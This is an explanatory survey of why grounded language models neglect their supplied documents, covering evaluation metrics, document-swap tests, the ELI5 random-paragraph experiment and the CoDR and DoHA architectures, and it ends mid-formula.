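# Why text generators neglect the document they are given and answer from the question or conversation alone

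## What grounded generation is and how document neglect is measured

Grounded text generation is the task of writing a reply based on a supplied document. The system, nowadays a language model, receives a direct input, which is a question or the conversation so far, and a document that holds the material for the answer. A person may attach the document, or a search system may pick it. Assistants that answer from a company's manuals work this way, as do search engines that reply in full sentences. A persistent fault of these systems is document neglect, in which the model writes much the same output as it would with another document or with none.

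*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of document neglect in a conversation about *The Social Network*, the film about the founding of Facebook. The document is a passage from the film's Wikipedia article. It describes the last scene, in which Mark Zuckerberg sends a friend request to a character named Albright and refreshes the page every few seconds. One speaker has just said that the ending seems cool because Zuckerberg goes off to hang out with his kids. A reply based on the passage could have been, "I don't think so, he sends Albright a friend request and keeps refreshing the page." GPT-2, a language model from 2019, instead replied, "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?" This reply is fluent and fits the conversation, but it would fit equally well if the passage were about a different part of the film.

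A reply that neglects the document can also look informative. *Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation* (Prabhumoye, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) lists replies that a model could produce from the conversation alone when the topic is *The Post*, a film about the *Washington Post*. One is "Yes, I agree". Another, "Yes, and the Times published it on the front page", sounds informed but is made up.

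### The task and the training

Prabhumoye and colleagues write the task as a conditional probability, p(x | c, d): the probability of the reply x given the direct input c and the document d. Each training example is a triple of document, direct input and a reply that a person wrote. (Papers on dialogue call c the "context", while later papers on question answering use that word for d.)

A language model produces x one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given c, d and the part of the reply already written. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps:

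p(x | c, d) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c, d).

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the words that people wrote, where p is the probability the model gave each word. With base-2 logarithms, a word has a loss of one bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, three bits if 1/8, and zero if the model predicted it with certainty. No term in the loss measures whether the model used the document, so any information that makes the next word easier to predict lowers the loss, whether or not it comes from the document.

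Many systems in 2021 were encoder-decoders. The encoder takes a text, usually the direct input and the document joined end to end, and turns each token into a vector. The decoder then uses these vectors to generate the reply.

The model draws on its input vectors through attention. For each position in the reply, it computes a weight for every input vector and takes the weighted average, so a vector with almost no weight has almost no effect. Self-attention relates the tokens of one text to each other, and cross-attention relates the reply to the encoder's output. Neither type of attention reserves any share of the weight for the document.

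### Why the push towards the document is weak

Take the best possible predictor that sees only the direct input. Its average loss per reply is the conditional entropy H(X | C), the uncertainty about the reply that remains after reading c. The best predictor that sees both inputs has an average loss of H(X | C, D). The gap between them is the conditional mutual information:

I(X; D | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | C, D).

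If a model already predicts replies as well as the direct input permits, using the document can lower its loss by at most this amount.

As an invented example, suppose that every reply has 20 words and that 30% of replies contain one word which the direct input leaves as an even choice between two options. The document settles that choice and helps with nothing else. This saves one bit in each of those replies, which averages 0.3 bits per reply, or 0.015 bits per word. If the model's loss is 3 bits per word, perfect use of the document lowers it by 0.5%. Yet a model that guesses will pick the wrong word in 15% of its replies, and a reader would notice those errors far more easily than the change in loss.

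The figure depends heavily on the data. If the document identifies one date among 1,024 equally likely ones, it saves ten bits on that word, and the saving rises to 3 bits per reply. The document saves nothing if the film is so famous that its title already gives the answer away, or if the people who wrote the training replies ignored the document. Even a small saving favors using the document, so the argument explains why a model may be slow to learn to use it but does not prove that it never will.

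Document neglect can also be tested in machine translation, where the sentence being translated corresponds to the direct input and the surrounding sentences correspond to the document. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) measured how much a single model's loss fell when it was given the surrounding sentences. They call this difference conditional cross-mutual information. It estimates how much that particular model gains from the surrounding sentences, and it is negative if they raise its loss. One neighbouring sentence brought most of the gain, and further ones added little. A pre-trained model made hardly any use of the preceding sentences in the source language. They write that such models "allow" the use of the surrounding text but "do not ensure" it.

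The researchers then blanked out random words of the current sentence during training. This made the other sentences more useful, and the models' measured use of them rose as the researchers blanked out more words. The loss argument predicts this rise, but the models were small, and the effect may differ in today's much larger ones.

*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) introduced CMU_DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 films and their Wikipedia articles. The researchers used a separate model of short word sequences to calculate the perplexity (two to the power of the loss in bits per word) of the replies that their models generated. They report a perplexity of 21.8 for a model without the article and 10.11 for one with it. This drop, equivalent to more than one bit of loss per word, shows that the generated replies became more predictable,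 but it does not measure how much the article helped to predict what people said.

### Grounded, true and well retrieved

An answer is grounded, or faithful, when the document supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. For example, if a reply to the remark about *The Social Network* mentions that the film came out in 2010, the reply is true but ungrounded, because the passage about the last scene gives no date. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) count such content as hallucination "even if it is true in the real world". In *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) instead use "hallucination" only for false or fabricated content and call other unsupported content unfaithful.

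Some models do respond to the document they are given. *Document grounded generation* (Prabhumoye, 2021) describes giving a trained model news articles containing inaccurate information and asking it to update Wikipedia text from them. The updates differed from article to article. A model that is sensitive to its document in this way will also repeat the document's errors.

Retrieval, the step in which a search system picks the document, can fail even when the model uses that document correctly. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, treats an answer as grounded only if it rests on the case law that governs the question. If the search step returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model cites it, the answer counts as "misgrounded", even though it adheres to the supplied text. A lawyer choosing a product needs this test, but an engineer cannot tell from a bad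 score whether to repair the search or the model. Experiments on neglect therefore usually fix the document in advance, so that search errors cannot affect the result.

### Comparing the answer with a text

The measures that are easiest to compute count shared words. BLEU counts the word sequences, commonly one to four words long, that an answer shares with a reference answer written by a person. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Word-level F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

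Good paraphrases score poorly on all three. Prabhumoye inspected 60 generated Wikipedia updates with ROUGE-L scores below 60 out of 100 and judged 43% acceptable variations. One scored 41 because it said The Smiths "perform their final show, at Brixton Academy in London", while the reference called it their last ever gig.

The opposite error, a high score for a model that ignored the document, matters more for neglect. Most words of a good answer follow from the direct input and ordinary grammar, so a model can match a reference closely without using the document. In the invented example above, a model that gets the disputed word wrong can still match the other 19. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, found a real case in translation. Of the designs they compared, one that handled the surrounding sentences in separate encoders had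 the best BLEU score from English into both German and French. Its performance stayed about the same when they replaced those sentences with random tokens.

Researchers can also apply the same formulas to the answer and the document, without the reference. The resulting scores partly reflect whether the writer had access to the document. In the CMU_DoG conversations, Zhou and colleagues measured an average BLEU of 0.22 with the article for speakers who could see it and 0.03 for those who could not. But an answer about a film will share words with an article about the same film even if the article had no influence on the answer. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) raises this objection to overlap and similarity measures in general, arguing that relevance to the question confounds them.

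Q², by Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, replaces word counts with questions. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. A question-writing model produces a question to which each marked phrase is the answer. A second model tries the question on the reply itself, and the procedure drops any question that does not lead back to the phrase.
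3. The second model answers the remaining questions from the document, or reports that it finds no answer.
4. Matching answers score 1. For differently worded answers, a further model judges whether one follows from the other: 1 if it does, 0 if they conflict, and a word-overlap score if neither holds. A missing answer scores 0. The average is the reply's score.

For the reply "coffee is very acidic", the procedure generates the question "What is very acidic?". The document describes coffee as slightly acidic, so the second model finds no answer and the score is correctly 0. Small talk can cause errors. One system wrote that purple was its favourite colour and lies between red and blue. The second half came from the document, but the answer to the question "What is purple?" was "my favorite color" in the reply and something else in the document. Pronouns that refer to earlier turns also lead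 to bad questions, and about 20% of randomly sampled replies yielded no usable question.

In simulated systems with between 5% and 25% inconsistent replies, Q² ranked the systems almost exactly as people did, with an average correlation of 0.98 against 0.88 for word overlap with the document and 0.31 for BLEU. Judging single replies is harder. Nandwani and colleagues tested several measures on the task of picking out faithful replies, with the document as the text for comparison and human labels as the standard:

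| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| BLEU | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Q² | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Precision here is the share of replies marked faithful that people also judged faithful. Even with Q², people judged nearly half of the replies marked faithful to be unfaithful.

The human labels in that test come from BEGIN, a benchmark that Dziri and colleagues built from 12,288 replies by four dialogue models. Three annotators labelled each reply as fully attributable to the document, not fully attributable, or generic. Generic replies, such as "I don't know about that", convey no information and so don't mislead anyone. About 70% of the replies were not fully attributable. On both the overlap measures and Q², unsupported replies that copied long stretches of the document scored higher on average than supported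 replies in new wording.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a stricter labelling scheme called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. An annotator first reads the reply and the conversation without the document and decides whether the reply's meaning is clear. The document is hidden at this stage because annotators who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in the reply. The annotator then sees the document and decides whether one could accurately say "according to the document" followed by the reply. Annotators do not judge whether the document itself is correct. In one example, the reply is "he was 25 years old", and the conversation shows that this refers to George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. The document gives his birth date and the month of release, so a reader can work out his age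 and the reply passes.

Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the document supported the generated text in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. On conversational question answering, annotators matched the consensus of two experts in 78% of cases and tended to be more lenient than the experts.

Rashkin and colleagues tested whether AIS scores depend on the document by training versions of T5, an encoder-decoder, with and without it. When the model had the document, 87% to 88% of its clear answers were labeled "supported", compared with 22% to 25% when it did not. An answer can therefore earn the label even when the model that wrote it never received the supporting text.

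A document can support a statement even if the model did not use the document to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may take "Berlin" from the document, or it may produce "Berlin" from remembered knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training, and then cite a document that happens to agree. The output is the same in both cases. Under the paper's definition, a citation is therefore faithful only if the document supports the statement and also has a causal effect on it. Comparing finished texts cannot establish that causal effect.

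### Changing the document and watching the answer

The document-swap test examines the causal half directly. The experimenter holds the direct input fixed, changes or removes the document, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The experimenter can replace the document with a random one, much as Mohammed and Niculae's translation experiment replaced the surrounding sentences with random tokens, or edit the document to state a different fact. The experimenter can also ask the same question with and without the evidence and count how often the model abstains, meaning it says the document does not contain the answer.

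Generating new answers is the most natural way to read off the effect, but probabilities give a finer scale. *The Laws of Context Allocation* keeps the answer that the model has already written, removes one document, and computes how much less likely each token of that answer becomes on average:

(1 / |x|) · [log p(x | c, d) − log p(x | c)],

where |x| is the number of tokens and, for simplicity, d is the only document. Without the division by length, this is the pointwise mutual information between reply and document. Averaged over people's replies instead of the model's own, it becomes the loss difference that Fernandes and colleagues measured in translation.

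Removal tests cannot detect the influence of a text that confirms what the model would have said without it, as in the Berlin example. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) deletes one piece of information at a time, asks the model again four times, and checks whether the answer stays the same. These tests can also miss the influence of two passages that state the same fact, since deleting either one leaves the fact in place. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition, crediting each part of a prompt only with information that the other parts do not supply.

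When a document agrees with what the model remembers, a correct answer does not show which source the model used. Replacing the fact in the document avoids this problem. If the edited document names Bonn and the model still writes Berlin, the answer did not come from the document. The model may not have used the passage at all, or it may have processed the passage but still answered from memory. The test cannot distinguish between these cases, but the answer is ungrounded in both.

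If an answer stays the same after material is deleted from the document, that doesn't always show that the model neglected the document. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar (2026) removed examples needed to solve linguistic puzzles and told three frontier models to abstain if the information was insufficient. The models rarely abstained, and often still gave the correct answer. Models that had memorised the puzzles would produce this result, and so might models that made a sound inference from general knowledge of languages.

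A changed answer shows that the model is sensitive to the text, but not that it used the right part. Mohammed and Niculae measured how much each input word contributed to the translation of the pronoun "it" into German. For a model trained only on single sentences, the surrounding text accounted for 90% of the contribution when they supplied it, but the words the pronoun referred to accounted for under 2%. For a model trained with surrounding sentences, the surrounding text accounted for less, 78%, and the words the pronoun referred to accounted for more, nearly 3%.

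Then there is the question of what would have happened without the edit. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the edit it gave the same answer and cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, citations followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases. (The planted words do state part of the claim, so a moved citation is weaker evidence of neglect than an answer that survives a contradictory document.)

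A variant of the experiment planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for some other sentence. By construction, the model cited that passage in 100% of the unedited runs. After the edit, it cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases. Planting the words therefore lowered the rate, so the high figure after the edit is not proof of widespread unfaithfulness.

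## A question-answering system that did as well with random documents

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that searches Wikipedia and writes paragraph-long answers to questions. It took first place on a public leaderboard. When they replaced the paragraphs it had retrieved with random ones from Wikipedia, its answers were about as good as before.

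### The questions and the leaderboard

The questions came from *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of about 270,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One user asked how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The dataset uses the answer with the most votes as the reference, though most questions have many possible good answers. The answers average 130 words. The forum's users wrote from whatever they knew, so Fan and colleagues searched a web archive afterwards and compiled about 860 words of extracts for each question. In a sample of 500 questions, the extracts contained the complete answer for 65%.

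Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) included ELI5 in *KILT*, a benchmark of eleven datasets that all rely on the same copy of Wikipedia. People had already written the ELI5 answers, so the team had to find pages that could support them. Search systems proposed four passages per question, and a passage counted as evidence if at least two of three annotators found it sufficient. The annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team found evidence for 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions, and the benchmark uses only those.

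KILT's combined score for retrieval and writing is called KILT ROUGE-L. An answer gets its ordinary ROUGE-L score if the system's top-ranked page is one the annotators accepted, and zero otherwise.

### How the system worked

The retriever turns each question and each Wikipedia paragraph into a vector of 128 numbers. It returns the seven paragraphs whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's vector. The ELI5 training data do not list the right paragraphs, so Krishna and colleagues trained the retriever on the answers instead. For a question with vector q and an answer with vector a, the loss is

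−log [ exp(q · a) / Σⱼ exp(q · aⱼ) ],

where the sum covers all the answers in a batch of 12,288. Lowering this loss moves each question towards its own answer and away from the others. When the system is in use, Wikipedia paragraphs take the place of the answers, on the assumption that a useful paragraph resembles an answer. The top-ranked page was an accepted one for 10.7% of test questions.

The generator was a Routing Transformer, a language model that saves computation by attending only to selected parts of a long text. It had 486 million parameters and could take in 8,192 tokens. The researchers first trained it on about 28,000 books published before 1919 to encourage long, coherent writing. They then fine-tuned it on ELI5 by joining the seven paragraphs, the question and the reference answer end to end and training the model to predict the answer.

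The system scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L on the test set. BART, an encoder-decoder, had scored 20.6 without documents and 17.4 with retrieved passages. The new system's combined score was 2.4, against 1.9 for the best earlier entry.

### Random paragraphs in place of retrieved ones

As a control, Krishna and colleagues gave the same trained model random paragraphs from Wikipedia instead of the retrieved ones. They compared both sets of answers with the reference answers and with the retrieved paragraphs, which the model did not see in the random condition.

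| Measure | With retrieved paragraphs | With random paragraphs | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L against the references | 24.42 | 24.20 | – |
| Words that also occur in the retrieved paragraphs | 52.3% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Two-word sequences that also occur there | 9.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Nouns and numbers that occur there but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% | 28.8% |

The last row is the most informative because it leaves out common function words and anything the model could have copied from the question. The retrieved paragraphs raised this overlap by 2.7 percentage points, and by 2.2 points in a second run with more random word choice, so they probably had a slight influence. But the model reached 31.7% without seeing the paragraphs, which is more than the human answers did. An answer's word overlap with the paragraphs was also nearly unrelated to its ROUGE-L score (the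 rank correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relation).

Volunteers also compared pairs of answers, one written with retrieved paragraphs and one with random ones, without knowing which was which. They judged which answered the question better at two settings of nucleus sampling, a rule that draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With p at 0.6, they chose the answer written with retrieved paragraphs in 40% of ratings and the one written with random paragraphs in 33%. With p at 0.9, they chose the retrieved version in 31% and the random version in 37%. The rest were ties. Differences of this size often arise by chance, and across both settings the retrieved version was chosen 130 times and the random version 127 times.

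The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Asked which answer was more factually correct, volunteers preferred answers generated with retrieved paragraphs by 10 ratings to 2 at the first setting, with 9 ties, and answers generated with random ones by 29 to 23 at the second. Most of the volunteers were computer science students, and they said they often did not know the subject well enough to judge.

The scores barely changed, so the simplest explanation is that the model made little use of the paragraphs in either condition. A drop would have been harder to interpret, because irrelevant text can confuse a model that does use its documents.

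### What retrieval bought

The model's perplexity on the human answers offers a finer measure. Retrieval lowered it from 18.1 to 17.8. In bits of loss, the saving per token is

log₂ 18.1 − log₂ 17.8 = log₂ (18.1 / 17.8) ≈ 0.024 bits.

The loss was about 4.2 bits per token, and the paragraphs reduced it by roughly 0.6%. Over a 150-token answer, the reduction totals 3.6 bits, enough to settle three or four choices between two equally likely words.

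This figure measures how much information the model extracted from the paragraphs. The information they contained about the answer, I(X; D | C), could have been much larger, and a better model would have extracted more of it. The retrieved paragraphs were at least on topic. Excluding words from the question, they contain 28.8% of the nouns and numbers in the human answers, while random paragraphs contain 15.1%. But much of that difference may be words that a model could guess from the question alone, which would save few bits. We can't tell from the two perplexities whether the retrieved paragraphs contained little useful information or the model failed to use what they contained.

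### Questions with a twin in the training data

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the model could do without documents partly because its training data already contained versions of most of the questions. Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping questions out of the validation and test sets if they shared too many distinctive words with another question, but that filter misses paraphrases that use different words. For each of 300 validation questions, Krishna and colleagues retrieved the seven most similar training questions and asked crowdworkers to compare them with the validation question. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic.

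The generator's answers fit this explanation. It could write about shielding electronics from solar flares with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields, even though the books in its first round of training all dated from before 1919. It presumably learned this from the ELI5 answers.

However, the system scored 24.8 on ROUGE-L for questions without a paraphrase and 24.3 for questions with one. If it had relied mostly on remembered answers, it should have scored lower on the questions without a paraphrase. Only about 50 questions lacked one, so the researchers also sorted the whole validation set with an automatic classifier, which found fewer paraphrases. By that division, the system scored 24.2 on questions without a paraphrase and 24.6 on the others. Either remembering a close match helped little, or ROUGE-L is too coarse to measure the help.

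A more direct test would swap the documents only for questions that have no paraphrase. The published averages don't rule out an effect on those questions. If documents made no difference to the other 81%, the overall gain of 0.22 points would amount to about 1.2 points on the remaining 19%.

Other results from the KILT benchmark suggest that overlap is not the whole explanation. Krishna and colleagues note that other researchers had found similar overlap in Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with short answers. Yet Petroni and colleagues report that adding retrieved passages to BART raised its share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions from 22% to 41%. On ELI5, adding them lowered BART's ROUGE-L score by about three points.

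### Answers that nobody wrote from the documents

In Natural Questions, annotators marked the answer on a Wikipedia page, so the right page often contains it word for word. The people who answered ELI5 questions never saw the pages that the retriever found. Krishna and colleagues suspect that this mismatch taught the model to ignore its documents. Their suspicion agrees with the loss argument, since the paragraphs seldom helped to predict the words a person chose. (Dialogue datasets can have the same fault, when people ignored a document that they had been given.)

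Having a suitable page at the time of answering made no measurable difference, so poor retrieval at that stage does not seem to explain the result. The top retrieved page was usually not an accepted one, but for about 23% of questions at least one retrieved page was. On those questions, ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved paragraphs and 23.91 with random ones.

Poor retrieval during training could still matter. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, propose that the paragraphs in the fine-tuning data rarely contained relevant information, so the model learned to rely on remembered knowledge. A model trained this way would still rely on that knowledge when a test question came with a good page. Of the proposed causes, the mismatch between documents and answers best explains the contrast with Natural Questions, but isolating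 its effect would require training the same generator on answers that people had written from the paragraphs.

### A score that copied questions can beat

ROUGE-L also proved to be a poor measure of the quality of long answers. Krishna and colleagues used it to score two kinds of useless answer on the validation set: the question repeated five times, and the answer to a random training question. They compared these scores with those of two earlier retrieval systems and of the longest human answer to each question, which they scored against the other human answers.

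| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an early system that trains retriever and generator together | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART with retrieved passages | 18.5 |
| The question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

The system scored higher than people on this measure, but volunteers preferred the longest human answer in 68% of ratings and the system's in 14%. An unrelated answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4 on the question about shielding electronics, while a human answer with practical advice on sealing the cage scored 18.6.

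Length accounts for part of this. When the researchers kept only the first tenth of each generated answer, the score fell from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating that tenth until it reached the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so a high score requires text that is both long and varied, which a generator trained on books produces in quantity.

The weakness of ROUGE-L helps explain how a system that neglected its documents could rank first, and it makes equal ROUGE-L scores poor evidence of equal quality. But it does not explain the neglect itself, which also appears in measurements of word overlap with the paragraphs. Human ratings, which also do not use ROUGE-L, showed no clear benefit from retrieval.

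KILT's combined score does not solve the problem, because it doesn't measure whether the answer used the page. Krishna and colleagues point out that a team could submit the output of a retriever and an unconnected generator and still do well. The system ranked an accepted page first for 10.7% of questions and averaged 23.2 on ROUGE-L. If the two results were unrelated, the combined score would be about 0.107 × 23.2 = 2.5, which is close to the actual score of 2.4.

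### Earlier tests with the passage or the question removed

Researchers had already encountered a similar problem in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a given passage, usually with a word or short phrase. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on versions of five popular datasets in which either the passage or the question carried no useful information. They made these versions by assigning passages or questions at random, or by filling the passage with gibberish around the possible answers.

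The results varied widely between datasets. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for the word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one model got 55.7% right from the question alone and 52.5% with the story. For prepositions the figures were 56.9% and 55.2%, which makes sense because the surrounding sentence is usually enough to identify a missing preposition. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles, the question alone gave 91% accuracy, against 93% with the passage.

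Models could also do well without the question. In Who-did-What, where the model must name a person missing from a news sentence, accuracy was 52% with the passage alone and 67% with both the passage and the question. A model can therefore depend on its document and still neglect the user's question.

Questions in two datasets were harder to answer with part of the input missing. On SQuAD, where the model picks out a stretch of the passage, the word-level F1 was 79.1 with both the passage and the question, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. On a set of CNN news articles, accuracy was 77.8% with both and 25.6% with only the question. The CNN set replaces names with anonymous labels, so a model could not answer from what it remembered about a person.

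Kaushik and Lipton's test trains a new model without the passage to measure how much of the task a model can do without it. The random-document test instead swaps the passage given to an already trained model to see whether that model depends on it. Only the random-document test would detect a model that neglects a document the task requires.

The original ELI5 paper, from 2019, contained the first kind of test. Fan and colleagues trained one encoder-decoder on questions alone and another on questions with documents. The first scored 22.7 ROUGE-L and the second 22.8. The model with documents did better at predicting single nouns given the correct words before them, getting 27.6% right against 21.7%. The documents, or the training on them, evidently had some effect that a comparison of whole answers missed. Even so, the near-tie in ROUGE-L suggested that a higher score on ELI5 need not come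 from better use of documents.

### Later systems that did respond to their documents

*Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step system meant to direct the generator to the relevant sentences.

1. A reading-comprehension model estimates, for each token in the retrieved documents, how likely it is to begin or end a piece of evidence. Adding up these probabilities within a sentence gives the sentence a score.
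2. A version of BART encodes each document separately with the question, and its decoder draws on all of them together.
3. At each step the system mixes two distributions over the next word: P(w) = g · P_gen(w) + (1 − g) · P_read(w). P_gen comes from the generator. P_read favours words from high-scoring sentences, and the model computes the weight g afresh for every word.

The researchers also gave the model practice in using documents. They blanked out 30% of the words in a million Wikipedia sentences and trained it to restore them with the help of other retrieved passages.

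The system took over first place for ELI5 on KILT, with a combined score of 2.62. Su and colleagues ran the random-paragraph control on a different dataset, MS MARCO, which consists of search queries with answers by crowdworkers. With random paragraphs, ROUGE-L fell from 24.72 to 22.84, below the 23.26 of a BART model given no documents, so this system did depend on what it retrieved. The reading model may not be the reason, however, since removing both it and the extra training lowered ROUGE-L by only 0.08.

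Human judges saw a much larger difference between those two versions. They found the full system more factually correct in 62% of comparisons and the reduced one in 4%. If the judges were right, the ROUGE-L scores barely reflected an improvement in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues went back to ELI5 with larger models that nobody had fine-tuned on pairs of ELI5 questions and retrieved paragraphs. They gave GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, either relevant documents, documents belonging to another question, or none. An automatic checker then estimated how many sentences of each answer the relevant documents supported:

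| Model | No documents | Random documents | Relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 34% | 74% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 28% | 60% |

Support was therefore about the same with random documents as with none, while relevant documents roughly doubled it. The random documents did shorten GPT-3.5's answers, from 219 words to 183 on average.

The study also included answers from WebGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to search the web and answer ELI5 questions from what it found. Human annotators judged 95% of its sentences fully supported, against 85% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Alpaca when given the same documents. So fine-tuning for long answers does not in itself lead to neglect. WebGPT's training included demonstrations by people who had gathered documents to answer the questions, and the ELI5 data lacked such documents. The models also differ in size and many other ways, so this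 result supports the mismatch explanation but does not prove it.

### Unsupported sentences in correct answers

A model that responds to its documents can still add information they don't contain. In Chen and colleagues' study, one question was how money travels through the stock market to a business. The documents explained what shares are, and the answer added, correctly, that one can buy them from a broker or an online platform, which the documents never mention. Such additions were the most common type of unsupported sentence, and the last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely to be unsupported as the others.

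Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, asked whether sentences like these come from the model's training data. He used models whose training text was wholly or partly public and checked each sentence against the retrieved documents and the five most similar passages in that text. For Pythia, which has 12 billion parameters, nearly half the sentences in answers that contained a correct answer string had no support in either source. For Falcon, which has 180 billion, about a quarter had none.

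Many of these sentences put a correct name in a false statement. Asked which waters surround Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, Pythia correctly named the Pacific Ocean and the Gulf of California, but wrote that the gulf connects the Pacific to the Atlantic. A scorer that checks only for the right names would mark this answer correct.

Bad retrieval can't explain all of it, because on two of the three datasets Stolfo supplied documents known to contain the answer. His figures may be somewhat high, because the search could miss a supporting passage in the training text. The automatic checker also looked at only one document at a time, so it rejected sentences that correctly combined information from two.

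### Which document contributed

These audits cannot show which document influenced an answer. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses the removal test described earlier to identify it. To check the method, the researchers built sets of documents in which exactly two contained an answer. They measured how often each method ranked a document with an answer above one without. Random ranking would score 0.5.

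When each set held 24 documents and the other documents came from unrelated searches, simple measures of similarity to the question scored close to 1, and the removal test scored 0.83. The researchers then used other documents that were on the same subject but lacked the answer. In sets of three, the similarity measures fell to between 0.44 and 0.48, while the removal test scored 0.88. A measure can therefore score very well in an experiment with random documents just by matching the topic.

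With this test, the researchers estimated that when the number of documents doubles, each document's chance of contributing falls by about 38%, so the number that contribute rises by only about a quarter.

They also separated the effect of new documents from the effect of answering repeatedly. Models with seven or eight billion parameters wrote twelve answers to each question, using two documents at a time. A single answer recovered 20% of the reference facts. Twelve answers together recovered 26% when the two documents stayed the same and 40% when each answer used two new ones, so most of the gain came from the new documents.

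On questions with lists of short factual answers, systems that used a larger share of their documents tended to recover more of the reference facts, with correlations of about 0.15, but on ELI5 the correlation was only 0.04.

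## Giving the document its own attention layer

The question-answering system that Krishna and colleagues tested received its paragraphs and the question as one string. Prabhumoye and colleagues argued that this format does not explicitly separate the two inputs. They changed the architecture so that the model processes the document separately, and tested the change on conversations and Wikipedia updates. They kept the same training examples and loss, so the new design could make the document easier to use but could not reward the model for using it.

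### The joined-input baseline

The baseline was BART, fine-tuned with the conversation c and the document d joined into one input, [c; d]. Self-attention in the encoder lets the tokens of the conversation and the document draw on each other. When the decoder then attends to the encoder's vectors, the architecture doesn't distinguish the document's vectors from the conversation's.

In their slides, Prabhumoye and colleagues show what this can lead to, using a conversation about *The Post*. One speaker has said that it was honourable of other newspapers to publish in solidarity with the *Post* and the *Times*. The document adds that the court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers and that Nixon demanded the *Post* be barred from the White House. BART replied that "that kind of union and solidarity is always needed", which it could have written without the document. The two new models, CoDR and DoHA,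 picked up new facts. CoDR replied, "Yes, but the newspapers won!" DoHA called it dangerous for the White House to ban the *Post*. (A strict annotator would accept CoDR's reply and reject DoHA's, because the document mentions only a demand for a ban and doesn't call it dangerous.)

### CoDR: encoding the conversation a second time

CoDR stands for Context Driven Representation, where "context" means the direct input. It works in three steps.

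1. The encoder reads the conversation and the document together: h_d = Encoder([c; d]). The baseline computes exactly the same thing.
2. The same encoder reads the conversation alone: h_c = Encoder(c).
3. The model joins the two sets of vectors end to end, h = [h_c; h_d], and the decoder attends to all of them at once.

The label h_d is a little misleading because h_d also includes vectors for the conversation's tokens. Suppose the conversation has 100 tokens and the document has 300. The baseline's decoder can then attend to 400 vectors, 300 of them for document tokens. CoDR's decoder can attend to 500, but the number for document tokens is still 300, so their share falls from 75% to 60%.

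CoDR therefore supplies no extra information from the document. It may still help, because the decoder now has two versions of the conversation, one influenced by the document and one not. Comparing the two could in principle help with the stated aim, which was to represent information that is in the document but not in the conversation.

### DoHA: a second cross-attention layer

Document Headed Attention, or DoHA, keeps both encodings but gives each its own cross-attention. Attention takes three inputs, called queries, keys and values:

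Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √k) V.

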